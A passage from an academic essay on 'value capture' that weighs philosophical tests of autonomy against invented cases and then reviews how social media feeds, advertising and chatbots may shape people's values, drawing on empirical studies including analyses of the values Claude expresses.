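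Ruth passes both versions easily, since she read about the process beforehand and wanted it to happen. Owen would probably have resisted if he had seen at the start where his photographs were heading. Whether he is alienated depends on how strong his regret is, and a mild wish to care less about likes may fall short of firmly wanting to repudiate them. If Denise saw a complete record of the posts and advertisements shown to her between the ages of thirteen and eighteen, she might be horrified, or she might shrug and say that her friends got the same ideas from their mothers.

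It is a serious objection that everyone absorbs values from sources they didn't choose. Denise might learn a picture of success from an algorithmic feed, while her cousin Claire learns the same picture from a mother who talks constantly about salaries and house prices. Neither girl chose her source or had another view of life to compare it with. Christman accepts that nobody is self-made, and he would apply the same test to both. Claire's values may fail if her mother punished every doubt, while Denise's may pass if she was free to think about what she saw. Mele's test mostly exempts very early upbringing, because a small child has little capacity for control that anyone could bypass, but it could apply to both girls at fifteen, when they had some of that capacity.

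So neither test gives parents a general advantage over feeds. There may still be good reasons to prefer the mother: Claire can argue with her, and the mother can notice that Claire is miserable at the beach and suggest the mountains. Both make it easier for Claire to change the value later, wherever it came from.

Tests of history can also be too strict about values that have changed since they were acquired. Suppose a widower bought expensive pans because an advertisement exploited his loneliness, and would have resisted had he understood this at the time. Ten years later he cooks every Sunday for his neighbours, from recipes he has altered to suit them. His love of cooking seems to fail the 1991 version of the test, although few people would say that it isn't his. The version based on alienation works better here, since he can be annoyed about the advertisement without wanting to give up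 cooking.

In *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman raises a different worry about tests like these, which is that some accounts of autonomy require more reflection and self-understanding than most people ever achieve. His own version depends only on how a person would react if she did reflect. She therefore doesn't have to reflect, but neither she nor anyone else can be sure of the result.

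### Answering for it

In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, Westlund (2011) describes an autonomous person as someone who holds herself answerable for her commitments. When someone has a legitimate reason to ask why she lives as she does, she feels she owes a reply and doesn't experience the question merely as outside pressure. The reply need not succeed. Westlund thinks answerability involves some humility, because a person who is really open to criticism must accept that she may turn out to have no good defence.

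Much of this debate concerns the philosopher Thomas Hill's invented character the Deferential Wife, who takes pride in putting her husband's interests first. Westlund thinks that such a wife can be autonomous if she is willing to consider why she defers. She isn't autonomous if her deference goes so deep that she hears every challenge as addressed through her to her husband. Even then she may be good at constructing arguments, but she has no sense that she ought to give one on her own behalf.

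People can defer to a metric in the same way. A law school applicant who is asked what makes the top school best may reply that the magazine has worked that out. When the physiotherapist asked Ruth why she had given up swimming, Ruth said that it didn't count. If she thinks she should be able to answer the next question, "count towards what?", she is answerable, even if she answers badly. She isn't answerable if she can only explain how the device works. Owen passes the test easily, because he would admit at once that he can't defend judging his pictures by their likes.

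Nobody has ever challenged Denise on her values. Westlund says that most people hold some deep values they have never had to defend, and that this alone doesn't make those values less autonomous. Their autonomy depends on how the person would respond if challenged. Someone so confident that she can't imagine being wrong is "gripped" by her values and doesn't govern herself, even if she has plenty of arguments for them. Denise's contentment doesn't show whether she is gripped by her values or governs herself.

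*Answerability*, a chapter on Westlund's theory, argues that answerability may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy, which also depends on a person's circumstances. Westlund's test will also seldom expose a value that everyone shares, because people are rarely asked to defend it. Denise can go for years among people who accept a salary as a complete answer, while her brother, who gave up a good job to repair accordions, has to explain himself at every family dinner. He wouldn't fail the test by explaining himself badly. Being answerable also doesn't oblige anyone to change, so Ruth could discuss her target humbly and then go out to finish her steps.

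### Aspiration and revision

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who are trying to acquire a value they don't yet fully understand. A student takes a music appreciation class because she suspects classical music is worth loving, although it bores her now. She may promise herself chocolate for sitting through a symphony, but she also acts for the sake of a value she expects to understand better later. Callard contrasts aspiration with ambition, in which a person pursues something, such as wealth or fame, whose value she thinks she already understands. As Nguyen notes, Callard also requires aspiration to begin with a desire to become the kind of person who has the value.

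Denise is ambitious in Callard's sense. She expects to get more of what she wants, but not to learn anything about why it is worth having. Ruth may have begun as an aspirant who wanted to become someone who enjoys exercise and used the step count as an incentive. Two years later, she is still exercising for the step count. Owen was never trying to become someone who cares about likes, so his attachment to them isn't aspiration.

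Aspiration is a demanding standard, and many ordinary values would fail it. A man who has always enjoyed his father's hobby of fishing isn't trying to become anyone new. Under a less demanding test, a value is one's own if experience could change it. The man's love of fishing would pass if he would fish less, or differently, once it began to bore him. He need not have reflected on the value, approved of it or traced where it came from.

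Ruth fails the test, since neither her sore knee nor her week of swimming changed the target. Owen is in between. His regret shows that he has learned something from experience, but he hasn't yet changed his photographs or how he judges them. Denise's result is unknown because nothing in her experience has yet counted against her plans.

### Oppression and the content of values

None of the tests described so far restricts what a person may value. Philosophers call such views formal, and both Dworkin and Christman accept that someone could autonomously choose a slavish life. Feminist philosophers have often found this hard to accept, since oppression can teach people to want their own subordination. Many of them developed relational accounts of autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* covers.

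Anita Superson argues in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005) that the usual conditions, such as full information and no mental illness, don't exclude slavish desires. A woman may know all the facts about her marriage and still think she matters less than her husband. Superson also requires that the person appreciate her own equal worth. This helps with the Deferential Wife but not much with value capture, because Ruth, Owen and Denise can all think they matter as much as anyone else, and Denise certainly does.

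Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, objects to formal views more generally. Their defenders usually agree that ignorance of relevant facts can undermine autonomy, but they don't say the same about blindness to what is worth caring about. Knutzen thinks they need to justify this difference. If Ruth's step counter overstates her steps by a fifth, a formal theorist can count her ignorance of this as a defect in her autonomy. But if she has lost sight of what exercise is for, which is surely the bigger mistake, the theorist has to treat that as her own affair. Knutzen also argues that formal views make it mysterious why other people should respect autonomy at all.

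Judging people's values by their content risks paternalism. If Denise isn't autonomous because she cares too much about money, other people may feel entitled to correct her. Serene Khader raises a similar worry in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020). She criticizes the view that a person can be autonomous only under good social conditions. On that view, someone who lives under oppression doesn't count as autonomous, so she loses the usual protection against interference just when she needs it. The view may also encourage her to seek independence even if she must give up a great deal. *Defending Relational Autonomy* (Humphries 2025) defends such theories against the charge of paternalism.

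A less drastic approach is to treat autonomy as having several parts, each of which a person can have to a different degree. In *How Progressive Are Multidimensional Accounts of Autonomy?*, Marway (2024) describes Catriona Mackenzie's account, which separates a person's opportunities, her skill at making choices that fit her identity, and her standing as someone who answers for herself. With an account like this, we can say that Denise has wide opportunities but little self-knowledge, which seems fairer than calling her autonomous or not.

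Judging correctly that a value is good does not settle whether it suits the person who holds it. Health is well worth valuing, and walking is good for most people. But this amount of walking is bad for Ruth's knee, and nobody could discover that by asking whether health or walking is worthwhile in general.

### Now or after years of experience

Ruth approved of the step counter when she bought it, and she still does. When she first approved of it, she had no experience of living by the count. She now has two years of that experience, but in that time she has also learned to judge her days by the number.

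Watson's cool moment removes the influence of a passing temper or a few drinks, but not one that has lasted for years. Callard thinks the later self has the greater authority, because the music student can't properly judge the value of music until she has learned to hear it. This is persuasive for music but risky as a general rule, since Beth will also approve of her new values in ten years, and the dean could cite her approval as proof that he was right.

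The later judgment is better evidence if experience could have reversed it. Two versions of Denise at fifty might both say that they would do it all again. One has spent every holiday in places her colleagues recommended and has compared herself only with them. The other spent a year on half pay looking after her nephew, borrowed a friend's leaky cabin for a summer, and went back to her old life because she had missed it. The second has much better grounds for what she says, because she tried living differently and might have come to prefer it. Early endorsement still matters for questions of consent, such as whether anyone wronged Ruth by selling her the device, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the value suits her.

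### The tests compared

The table applies the main tests to the three users as they are now. Several entries are judgment calls because the users' stories leave out some facts.

| Test | Ruth and her steps | Owen and his likes | Denise and her idea of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she or he want to be moved by it? (Frankfurt) | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Does it match what the person judges good? (Watson) | Depends on how she defines health | Probably fails | Passes |
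| Does the person understand what suits them? (Brown) | In part | In part | Doubtful |
| Would the person accept how it arose? (Christman) | Passes | Probably fails | Probably passes |
| Did it arise without bypassing their control? (Mele) | Passes, since she arranged it | Probably passes | Uncertain |
| Does the person hold themselves answerable for it? (Westlund) | Uncertain | Passes | Unknown, since nobody has asked |
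| Is the person trying to grasp its value better? (Callard) | Perhaps at first, not now | Fails | Fails |
| Does the person appreciate their equal worth? (Superson) | Passes | Probably passes | Passes |
| Does it change in response to experience? | Fails | In part | Unknown |

Two cases can help show whether any of these tests detects a lack of tailoring rather than a lack of reflection. Ruth reflected but didn't adjust, while the man who turned his family's large dinners into soup for one friend did so without ever thinking about it. A test for tailoring should pass him and fail her, and a test that required reflection would do the opposite. Frankfurt's, Christman's and Mele's tests probably pass both. Both could also pass Westlund's, if they would feel they owed an answer to anyone who asked.

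*Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* gives a reason not to hold the man's lack of reflection against him. It argues that counterexamples defeat undemanding standards of reflection, and that demanding standards exclude people who plainly seem autonomous. On this view, autonomy depends on whether a person's actions flow from her substantive commitments, and no procedure of reflection confers it. The man with the soup does well by that standard, but Ruth may too, because she is committed to her steps.

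Only the test of whether a value changes in response to experience clearly separates Ruth from the man. Callard's test comes close. Ruth fails it because she has stopped trying to learn what exercise is worth, but the man would probably fail it too, since he was never trying to become more hospitable.

Even this test shows only that someone would adjust a value, not that she has. A teacher may have inherited an idea of a good lesson that has suited every class so far. She would change it if her pupils stopped learning, so she passes the test even though she has never had to. Finding out whether someone does adjust a value requires looking at what happened when it served her badly. Ruth's week in the swimming pool provides that kind of evidence. There is none yet for Denise, because everything has gone to plan.

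## How feeds, advertisements and chatbots could pass on values

A platform can influence what people value in at least four ways. First, it can display scores such as likes, followers and streaks. Owen, for example, started to judge his photographs by the number of likes they received. Second, it can order posts by an objective that users never see. Third, it can carry advertisements that link friendship, success or health to a product. Denise learned what success looks like from feeds and advertisements, without ever being shown a score for her life. Fourth, it can offer a chatbot whose advice involves weighing one value against another.

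All four can reach people whose values are rich or still forming, as Nguyen's definition requires. They differ in whether they show the user an explicit expression of a value, and in how easily that expression could come to dominate her decisions unaltered.

| Route | Does the user meet an explicit expression of a value? | Could it dominate her decisions, unmodified? |
|---|---|---|
| Visible scores | Yes, usually a number | Yes |
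| Hidden ranking objective | No, unless the platform reveals it | Not directly |
| Advertisements | Sometimes, though often a vague one | Possibly, if she starts to judge herself by what she owns |
| Chatbot advice | Sometimes, in a phrase or a verdict | Possibly, if she regularly hands over her judgments |

### Scores on the screen

Visible scores, such as the Twitter likes in Nguyen's example, fit the definition best. The platform decides what counts as a like. Owen could privately treat a like from his oldest friend as worth ten from strangers, but the site would still display the ordinary total. He also sees a new total whenever he posts, so he constantly practices judging by it.

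A displayed score doesn't capture the values of everyone who pursues it. White cites research on exercise games whose players found ways to raise their step counts without exercising. Someone who shakes his phone on the sofa to win a bet with a colleague may care only about the bet. If he goes to bed feeling he has had an active day, the count has replaced exercise as his standard.

### An objective the user never sees

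Suppose a video site orders its clips by predicted viewing time. A woman who joined for the news finds after a year that she loves watching people restore old furniture. This is a preference shift, a change in a user's tastes caused by what a system has shown them. But she hasn't adopted viewing time as a value. She has never seen the predicted times, and she wouldn't think a clip was better because it kept her watching longer.

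A hidden objective is therefore not an explicit expression of value for the people whose feeds it orders. The order itself is not one either, because few people think the top post in their feed is the best thing anyone wrote that day. Law school applicants, by contrast, took the order of the rankings as a measure of quality. A list headed "Top 10 this week" is more like those rankings, because viewers can infer a standard from it.

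Hidden ranking can still contribute to capture indirectly, by influencing how many likes Owen's photographs get. It also affects which ideals people see. If Denise lingered over posts about buying a house by thirty, a system built to increase engagement would probably have shown her more of them. Other people wrote the posts, but the ranking helped determine how often she saw them.

The same objective can be hidden from viewers but visible to the people who make the videos. If the site shows film-makers their average viewing time, one of them may start to think a scene is good whenever nobody skips it. She sees an explicit metric, which could capture her values even though it only shifts her audience's preferences. Recommenders that plan over long periods may have an incentive to shift preferences, but even a deliberate shift isn't capture unless users adopt a standard.

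### Products that stand for something else

White draws on John Waide's 1987 account of advertising. Waide wrote that advertisers look for a "non-market good", something people want deeply but can't, strictly speaking, buy, such as friendship or the esteem of others. They then tie it to a product. In White's own examples, Nike is tied to being cool and Apple to professional success. White regards this as a kind of value capture because it reduces a complex value to something a person can get by shopping.

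An advertisement that presents shoes as cool could change a boy who buys them in two ways. He may come to believe that the shoes will make his classmates like him, which he could learn is false if he wears them for a term and still has no friends. Or he may come to think that being cool just means owning the shoes, whatever his classmates think of him. Only the second change is value capture, and it is probably much rarer. Most advertisements also give no definite standard that he could apply to himself. A diet advertisement with a target weight comes closer to giving one than a picture of a runner does.

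Waide also noticed that products sometimes deliver part of what their advertisements promise, because other people have seen the advertisements too. As he put it, "We become enforcers for the advertisers." If the boy's classmates tease anyone in cheap trainers, he is right that the expensive ones will help. If he buys them but despises the whole practice, he is only responding to an incentive, like the law school dean who chases a ranking she disagrees with.

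### The control argument

White's main target is a popular explanation of what is wrong with feeds and targeted advertising. White discusses them together under the name "automated influence", a term from Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, for the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and to deliver targeted interventions that shape their behaviour. According to White, the popular explanation is everywhere in academic and journalistic writing, but hardly anyone spells it out. White reconstructs it as follows and calls it the control argument:

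1. Things in a person's surroundings can capture her attention automatically.
2. She can't prevent this from happening.
3. The persuasive design of feeds and advertisements captures, and so controls, attention in this way.
4. A sustained loss of control over attention is harmful.
5. So automated influence is harmful because its design reliably and frequently makes people lose control of their attention.

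Many people will recognise the experience in a joke by the comedian Esther Povitsky, which White quotes and two defenders of the view use as an illustration. Povitsky says she buys books and opens them, "And then I black out and I'm on Instagram".

White's first objection is that the argument relies on an outdated picture of attention. Psychologists used to distinguish two ways in which attention is controlled. In top-down control, attention follows a person's current goals, as when she searches a room for her keys. In bottom-up control, it goes to whatever stands out physically, such as a flashing light. The control argument works only if feeds capture attention in the bottom-up way and the user's goals can't prevent it. But Awh and colleagues argued in 2012 that people's attention also depends on what they have selected before and what rewards it brought, which fits neither kind. Todd and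 Manaligod proposed in 2018 that psychologists replace the division with a single map of priorities, shaped by learning, meaning, emotion and motivation. On this newer picture, the pull of a notification depends partly on the person receiving it. For example, a message alert distracts a man waiting to hear from his daughter more than it distracts his colleague.

The second objection is that much targeted advertising has little effect. Most of White's figures come from Tim Hwang's book *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020). About a third of clicks on display advertisements are accidental or come from bots. In a 2009 study, around 8% of users made 85% of the clicks. Most clicks come from loyal customers who would probably have bought the product anyway. A 2013 study of more than a million customers found that online advertisements had little or no effect on people between 20 and 40. When banner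 advertisements first appeared in 1994, 44% of viewers clicked on them, compared with less than 1% by the time of Hwang's book. White suggests that people have seen so many of them that they now ignore them.

White adds that the control argument makes it hard to criticise how people use their phones. If a father couldn't look up from his screen, it makes no sense to blame him for failing to notice his child.

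### White's alternative

White thinks that the harms are real but that value collapse explains them better. On this account, users could attend to other things, but the values they have picked up give them less and less reason to do so.

White argues that this happens at two levels. One is the level of engagement, where platforms gather data about people. A company that wants to sell attention has to measure it, so it reduces attention to clicks, views and likes, which then shape what the company looks for in its users. Developers of mental health apps, for example, often judge success by downloads, clicks and time spent in the app, although these don't measure how users feel or whether their lives have changed. Users see some of the same numbers. When an app resembles a game, they may adopt the numbers as goals and lose interest in what the numbers don't measure.

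White goes too far in saying that what a company values about its users and what the users come to value are ultimately the same thing. A company may care about minutes per session while its users never think about it. The two coincide only when the company shows users the number and they adopt it as a goal.

At the level of delivery, where people receive recommendations and advertisements, White combines Waide's account with an argument about scale. White quotes Benn and Lazar, who say that it is hard to get very upset about one person being nudged into spending slightly more than planned, but that small effects can add up across a population. They call this "stochastic manipulation". In a hypothetical case, an advertisement that changes the choice of one viewer in 500 makes no difference to almost everyone who sees it, but if ten million people see it, 20,000 of them choose differently.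 Benn and Lazar are mainly concerned about competition and the power this gives to a few large platforms. White thinks stochastic manipulation also lets those who hold that power increasingly dictate what it means to be healthy, successful or attractive, and that these ideas then narrow people's attention much as metrics do.

### How well White's case holds up

The research on attention is evidence against the claim that users *cannot* prevent capture. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that they find it very difficult, and many critics of feeds need only that second claim. The laboratory work that White uses to support value collapse seems to help those critics. In an experiment by Anderson and colleagues (2011), people unknowingly learned to associate a colour with winning money. When they later had to search for something else, the colour still slowed them down, even though it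 was now irrelevant to the task. Their attention went to something that had been rewarded in the past, against their current goal, which is quite close to what people complain about with their phones.

The experiment is also very different from a real feed. White admits this, and that the experiment may confuse value with reward, but thinks the larger rewards of social media should make the effect stronger. A bigger problem is that nobody in the experiment came to value the colour. The result shows that past rewards draw attention, while value collapse is the claim that holding an explicit value makes people overlook things that might have changed their minds. One could test this claim by checking whether people who start counting likes later notice less about their friends than they did before.

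The evidence about advertising bears on only part of the control argument. Advertising's weak effects count against the idea that platforms can make people buy whatever the platforms choose. They don't show that feeds do little to keep people scrolling, since someone can ignore every advertisement and still scroll until one in the morning.

Even on that narrower point, the evidence is old. The figures run from 1994 to 2023, and the studies of how users respond date from 2009 and 2013. They can't show how effective current systems are, especially systems that can write a different advertisement for each viewer. White says in a note that language models might make advertising more effective, or might only add more advertisements to a market that already has too many. New click rates wouldn't settle the question either, because a company that wants its brand to seem cool may not expect anyone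 to click. A more informative test would be to withhold a company's advertisements from one random group for several months while another group still sees them, and then compare what the two groups buy and what they say a successful life involves.

White's two uses of advertising are also in tension. If people have learned to ignore advertisements, the advertisements are less likely to change what they value. Adding up small effects doesn't solve this, because 20,000 people can switch to another brand of shoe without changing their idea of a good life. White needs something more, such as Waide's enforcers. A few thousand converts in the right schools might change how everyone else is judged for their shoes, though many of the others would then be responding to an incentive.

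White also relies on Nguyen's 2020 definition of value capture, which includes harm. White would have to show the harm separately under Nguyen's 2024 definition.

White's account works better for visible scores than for advertisements. Owen can put his phone down whenever he wants, so the control argument barely applies to him. But when he is out walking with his camera and no signal, he still skips scenes he thinks nobody would like.

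### The values that chatbots express

When someone asks a chatbot whether to take a job in another city, the answer will give some weight to money, adventure and the people she would leave behind. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude, the chatbot made by their employer, Anthropic, handles such questions. They began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended more on judgment than on facts. They defined a value as any consideration about what is good or worthwhile that seemed to guide a reply. For instance, if a user complains that his role at work doesn't suit him and Claude suggests that he reshape it himself, the reply expresses "personal agency". Claude models did the labelling to protect privacy.

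The result was a list of 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). These mostly describe how to be a good assistant, and few users are likely to adopt them as goals in life. Other values depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries", for example, came up unusually often when people asked for relationship advice.

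Huang and colleagues also classified how Claude responded to the values that users expressed. It supported them in 42.7% of the conversations, acknowledged them neutrally in 9.6%, and resisted them in 5.4%. In another 6.6% it reframed them, accepting the user's concern but suggesting a different way of looking at it. The remaining conversations contained no clear values to respond to. Excluding those, Claude supported the user's values about two thirds of the time, reframed them about a tenth of the time, and resisted them about a twelfth of the time. Strong resistance mostly occurred when users wanted harmful or unethical content.

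Claude seems to reinforce the values people bring to it far more often than it opposes them or offers others. That is mostly good for someone whose values suit her. But if Denise asked for help reaching a six-figure income, she would probably get a good plan and some encouragement, and her idea of success would become a little more settled. Users are perhaps most likely to meet an unfamiliar value when Claude reframes their own, which happened disproportionately in conversations about mental health and relationships. However, the study can't establish how often Claude introduced a value, because it didn't record whether Claude or the user raised each one first. Claude may also have been inclined to find helpfulness in its own replies.

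A follow-up published in July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, compared three newer Claude models in 20 languages. It used 309,815 conversations, which The Decoder dates to two weeks in May. Anthropic grouped the values into 339 broader ones and looked for the contrasts that best summarised them, such as warmth against rigour and deference against caution. The four main contrasts captured only 15% of the variation. Differences between the models were small compared with differences between conversations. The largest difference between models was Opus 4.7's lean towards caution, at about a quarter of a standard deviation from the average. Claude leaned towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and towards rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic points out that two people who ask about the same business plan in Hindi and in Russian may come away with different ideas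 of how good it is. Anthropic didn't measure how any of this affects users.

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots consistently favour some values over others. It used 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit advice forums, each a choice between two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, identified the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped these values under four headings: growth, security, achievement and connection. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash then picked an option in every dilemma without explaining why. Each heading's score is the average of its win rates against the other three, so a score of 0.5 means it won as often as it lost.

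Connection ranked last in all three models, and growth ranked above security. But the models gave more weight to security and less to growth in the women's forum than in the careers forum. Chen and colleagues warn that chatbots which favour the same values everywhere could make people's values more alike.

A score below 0.5 doesn't prove that a model undervalues connection. People tend to write to a friendship forum when a friendship is going badly, so the option that preserves it may often be the worse one. Comparing the models with thoughtful human advisers on the same dilemmas would help to distinguish bias from good advice. The study also assumes that each option expresses one value, and newer models have replaced the three it tested. It made the models choose one option, whereas a chatbot in ordinary use can set out both sides and leave the decision to the user. But *Deflecting the Value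 Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) found that even chats without a recommendation briefly shifted users' priorities towards their own interests.

### Advice without a score

Suppose Owen asks a chatbot whether to lend money to an old friend who hasn't repaid him before. The reply is much less like a metric than his likes are, because it has no total to compare with last week's or somebody else's. It can take into account that the friend has just lost his job, and the advice may change if Owen adds that the friend once put him up for six months. He can also ask for reasons and disagree with them. Developers may want this flexibility. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, distinguishes training a model to follow clear rules from cultivating its judgment.

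A person can still take a phrase from advice and apply it unchanged elsewhere. If the chatbot tells Owen that a friendship needs healthy boundaries, he may find the phrase useful in this case. It is also short, respectable and easy to repeat without explanation. A year later he may be judging all his friendships by whether they respect his boundaries, including the one with a widowed neighbour who drops in unannounced and whose company he used to enjoy. A phrase like this can express a value explicitly without containing a number. Owen could have picked up the same phrase from a magazine or his sister, but a popular chatbot advises millions of people while his sister advises a few, so even a slight tendency to describe friendship in one way could spread widely. Benn and Lazar's point about small effects seems at least as relevant here as in the shoe example.

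For the phrase to capture Owen, it would have to govern his decisions about friendship, and most people probably don't rely on a chatbot that heavily. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that users were handing over their moral judgments. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand was severe, meaning that the user did this systematically, for example by saying that she trusted only Claude's ethical guidance. They detected no case in which a user had made a value judgment that was not true to her own values, but they regard their estimates of such harm as a lower bound. One of the signs they looked for was regret, which someone as content as Denise would never express. They also looked at each conversation separately, and it would take many to find out whether Owen now judges every friend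 by the same phrase.

Personalised chatbots might avoid giving everyone the same values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes a method that builds a profile of each user from a questionnaire covering 19 values. The system then works out which values are relevant to each question the user asks and combines them with the profile to decide what the reply should favour. The results were uneven, and self-enhancement values, such as achievement, were the hardest to steer.

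Such a chatbot would fit its advice to the user, but her profile would still be an explicit and standardised statement of what she values. Denise might fill in the questionnaire at twenty-five and rate achievement far above everything else. If nobody asked her again, the chatbot could still be using those answers to advise her at forty, even if her values had changed.

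## What studies of users show

Most research on how platforms affect their users measures something other than value capture, such as posting habits, political opinions or satisfaction with a feed. Good evidence of capture would have four marks:

1. The person's aims have changed, and not only her behaviour. She may post more photographs just because she has more free time.
2. She has adopted the new aim in the form in which the platform supplied it.
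3. The new aim wins out over her other aims in the same part of her life.
4. The new aim persists after she stops using the system that supplied it.

The first three marks follow Nguyen's definition. The fourth, persistence after the system is removed, doesn't, because a streak could capture someone only while the app displays it. But removing the system also removes its incentives, which helps to establish whether an aim changed at all. If Owen's social network hid all likes, a user who had wanted them only to impress his friends would have no reason to keep chasing them, while Owen might still pick the photographs he thinks would have got many likes. Persistence alone proves little, since habits also outlast their causes, as when people reach for phones they have left at home.

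### Likes, outrage and step counts

*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on several platforms. People posted sooner when likes were coming in at a higher rate, roughly as a theory of reward learning predicts. An online experiment with 176 participants confirmed that likes caused part of this effect.

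Likes also affect what people post. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues analyzed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. Users who received more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again later. Two experiments with 240 people in total supported the finding.

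Both studies show that people's behaviour changed, but not whether their aims did. A campaigner against a local landfill might use likes as information about her audience, learn that angry posts reach more people than polite ones, and start writing angry posts. Another campaigner might write the same posts because she now thinks a post is good if it gets a lot of likes. To tell the two apart, researchers could ask each woman to judge her old posts with the likes hidden, or to choose between a post that would be popular and one that would bring ten people to the planning meeting.

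Etkin's *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016) comes closer to Ruth's case. In six experiments, measuring an activity such as walking or reading led people to do more of it but enjoy it less. Etkin argues that measurement draws attention to output, which makes a pleasant activity feel like work. This supports part of Nguyen's worry about metrics, but the harm doesn't depend on value capture, since a person can enjoy her walk less without caring about the number for its own sake.

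Etkin's results on persistence are some evidence against capture, because measurement could make people less likely to continue the activity afterwards. Someone captured by her step count would presumably want to keep walking. But the experiments were short, and Ruth had two years to get attached to her target.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Researchers can test persistence more directly by taking an algorithm away. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned active American users of X (formerly Twitter) to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. The chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The algorithmic feed adds posts from other accounts and changes the order. Before the experiment,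 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and the rest used the chronological one, so the experiment turned the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

Turning on the algorithmic feed moved opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Across all the questions about policy and current news, the shift was small, at 0.12 of a standard deviation, which would put the average person who switched at about the 55th percentile of those who didn't.

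Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people who follow accounts because of the algorithm still see those accounts' posts in a chronological feed. Among participants who shared their account details, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

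The change in people's policy priorities is the closest this study comes to showing a change in values. But someone may put immigration first because the posts have convinced her that it is rising fast, which is a change of belief. Neither party loyalty nor dislike of the other party changed in either group. In its summary of the study, the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues may shift more easily than political identities, which might take much longer than a few weeks to change.

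There is less evidence on the next two marks. The algorithm didn't give users an explicit value, though an activist's slogan might have, and the survey didn't ask whether people adapted what they read. Participants ranked policy areas against each other, which tests whether immigration matters more to them than health care, but not whether politics has started to crowd out their friendships or sleep.

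The evidence of persistence is also weaker than it looks. Nobody in the experiment started using the algorithm and then stopped. Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence by comparing two groups, which may differ in ways the survey didn't record. For example, people who had chosen the chronological feed may care more about control and react differently to the same posts. A more basic problem is that people still followed the same accounts after the algorithm was turned off, so they could still be hearing the same arguments every day. A stricter test would also remove those accounts and ask about opinions some months later.

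*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports another experiment on X, in which researchers increased or reduced the amount of hostile partisan content in people's feeds for a week. This changed people's feelings towards the other party by about as much as they ordinarily change in three years. The researchers measured the effect the day after the experiment and did not test whether it lasted. A small change in feelings towards a party is also quite different from adopting a new standard for one's life.

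According to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), switching to a chronological feed makes the debate as a whole less segregated, because users spread their attention more evenly over the people they already follow. This could happen without any user's values changing.

### When clicks and answers disagree

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people choose, from stated preferences, which people report. Feeds that maximise engagement rely on revealed preferences, such as clicks, which can differ from what people say they want. This gap alone does not show that a feed has corrupted people's values, because it has several possible causes. Some forms of capture would also make the gap disappear.

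In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that put the newest tweets first. The ranking amplified emotional tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected, so they still had some standard of their own by which the feed did badly. This is evidence against wholesale capture, at least for political tweets, but it does not rule out application capture.

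Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied the gap with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react to them as they would on social media. They then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them, giving more coins to the types they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave clearly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but didn't engage with the high-quality sources any more.

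The study doesn't measure how common such gaps are, because Kim and colleagues excluded four people who didn't show one. They took the gap's existence as established and wanted to find out how people explain it. The set-up also makes a gap more likely. Participants had a timer and instructions to react instinctively in the first task but had to weigh one post against another in the second, so most people would probably look less thoughtful in the first.

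Suppose Hannah gives eight of her ten coins to careful reporting, then spends her minute on a post claiming the moon landings were fake. One explanation is weak will. She does value careful reporting, but the other post is more exciting and she gives in.

Another explanation is social desirability, people's tendency to give answers that make them look good. Hannah may have little interest in careful reporting and hand out her coins to impress the researchers. In that case, her clicks are the better guide to what she wants, and a feed that followed her stated preferences would bore her.

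Hannah may also have made a mistake, such as thinking that the moon-landing site is careful reporting. Two of Kim and colleagues' participants wanted to build trustworthy and educational feeds but knew too little about American news sources to do it, and they ended up choosing much as an engagement algorithm would.

Finally, a metric may have captured Hannah's idea of being informed. She still says she wants to be well informed, but she now feels well informed once she has seen whatever has the most shares that day. She clicks on the moon-landing post because 40,000 people have shared it. This is application capture. Her coins and clicks differ because the coins reflect her old value, while the clicks follow the new standard for meeting it.

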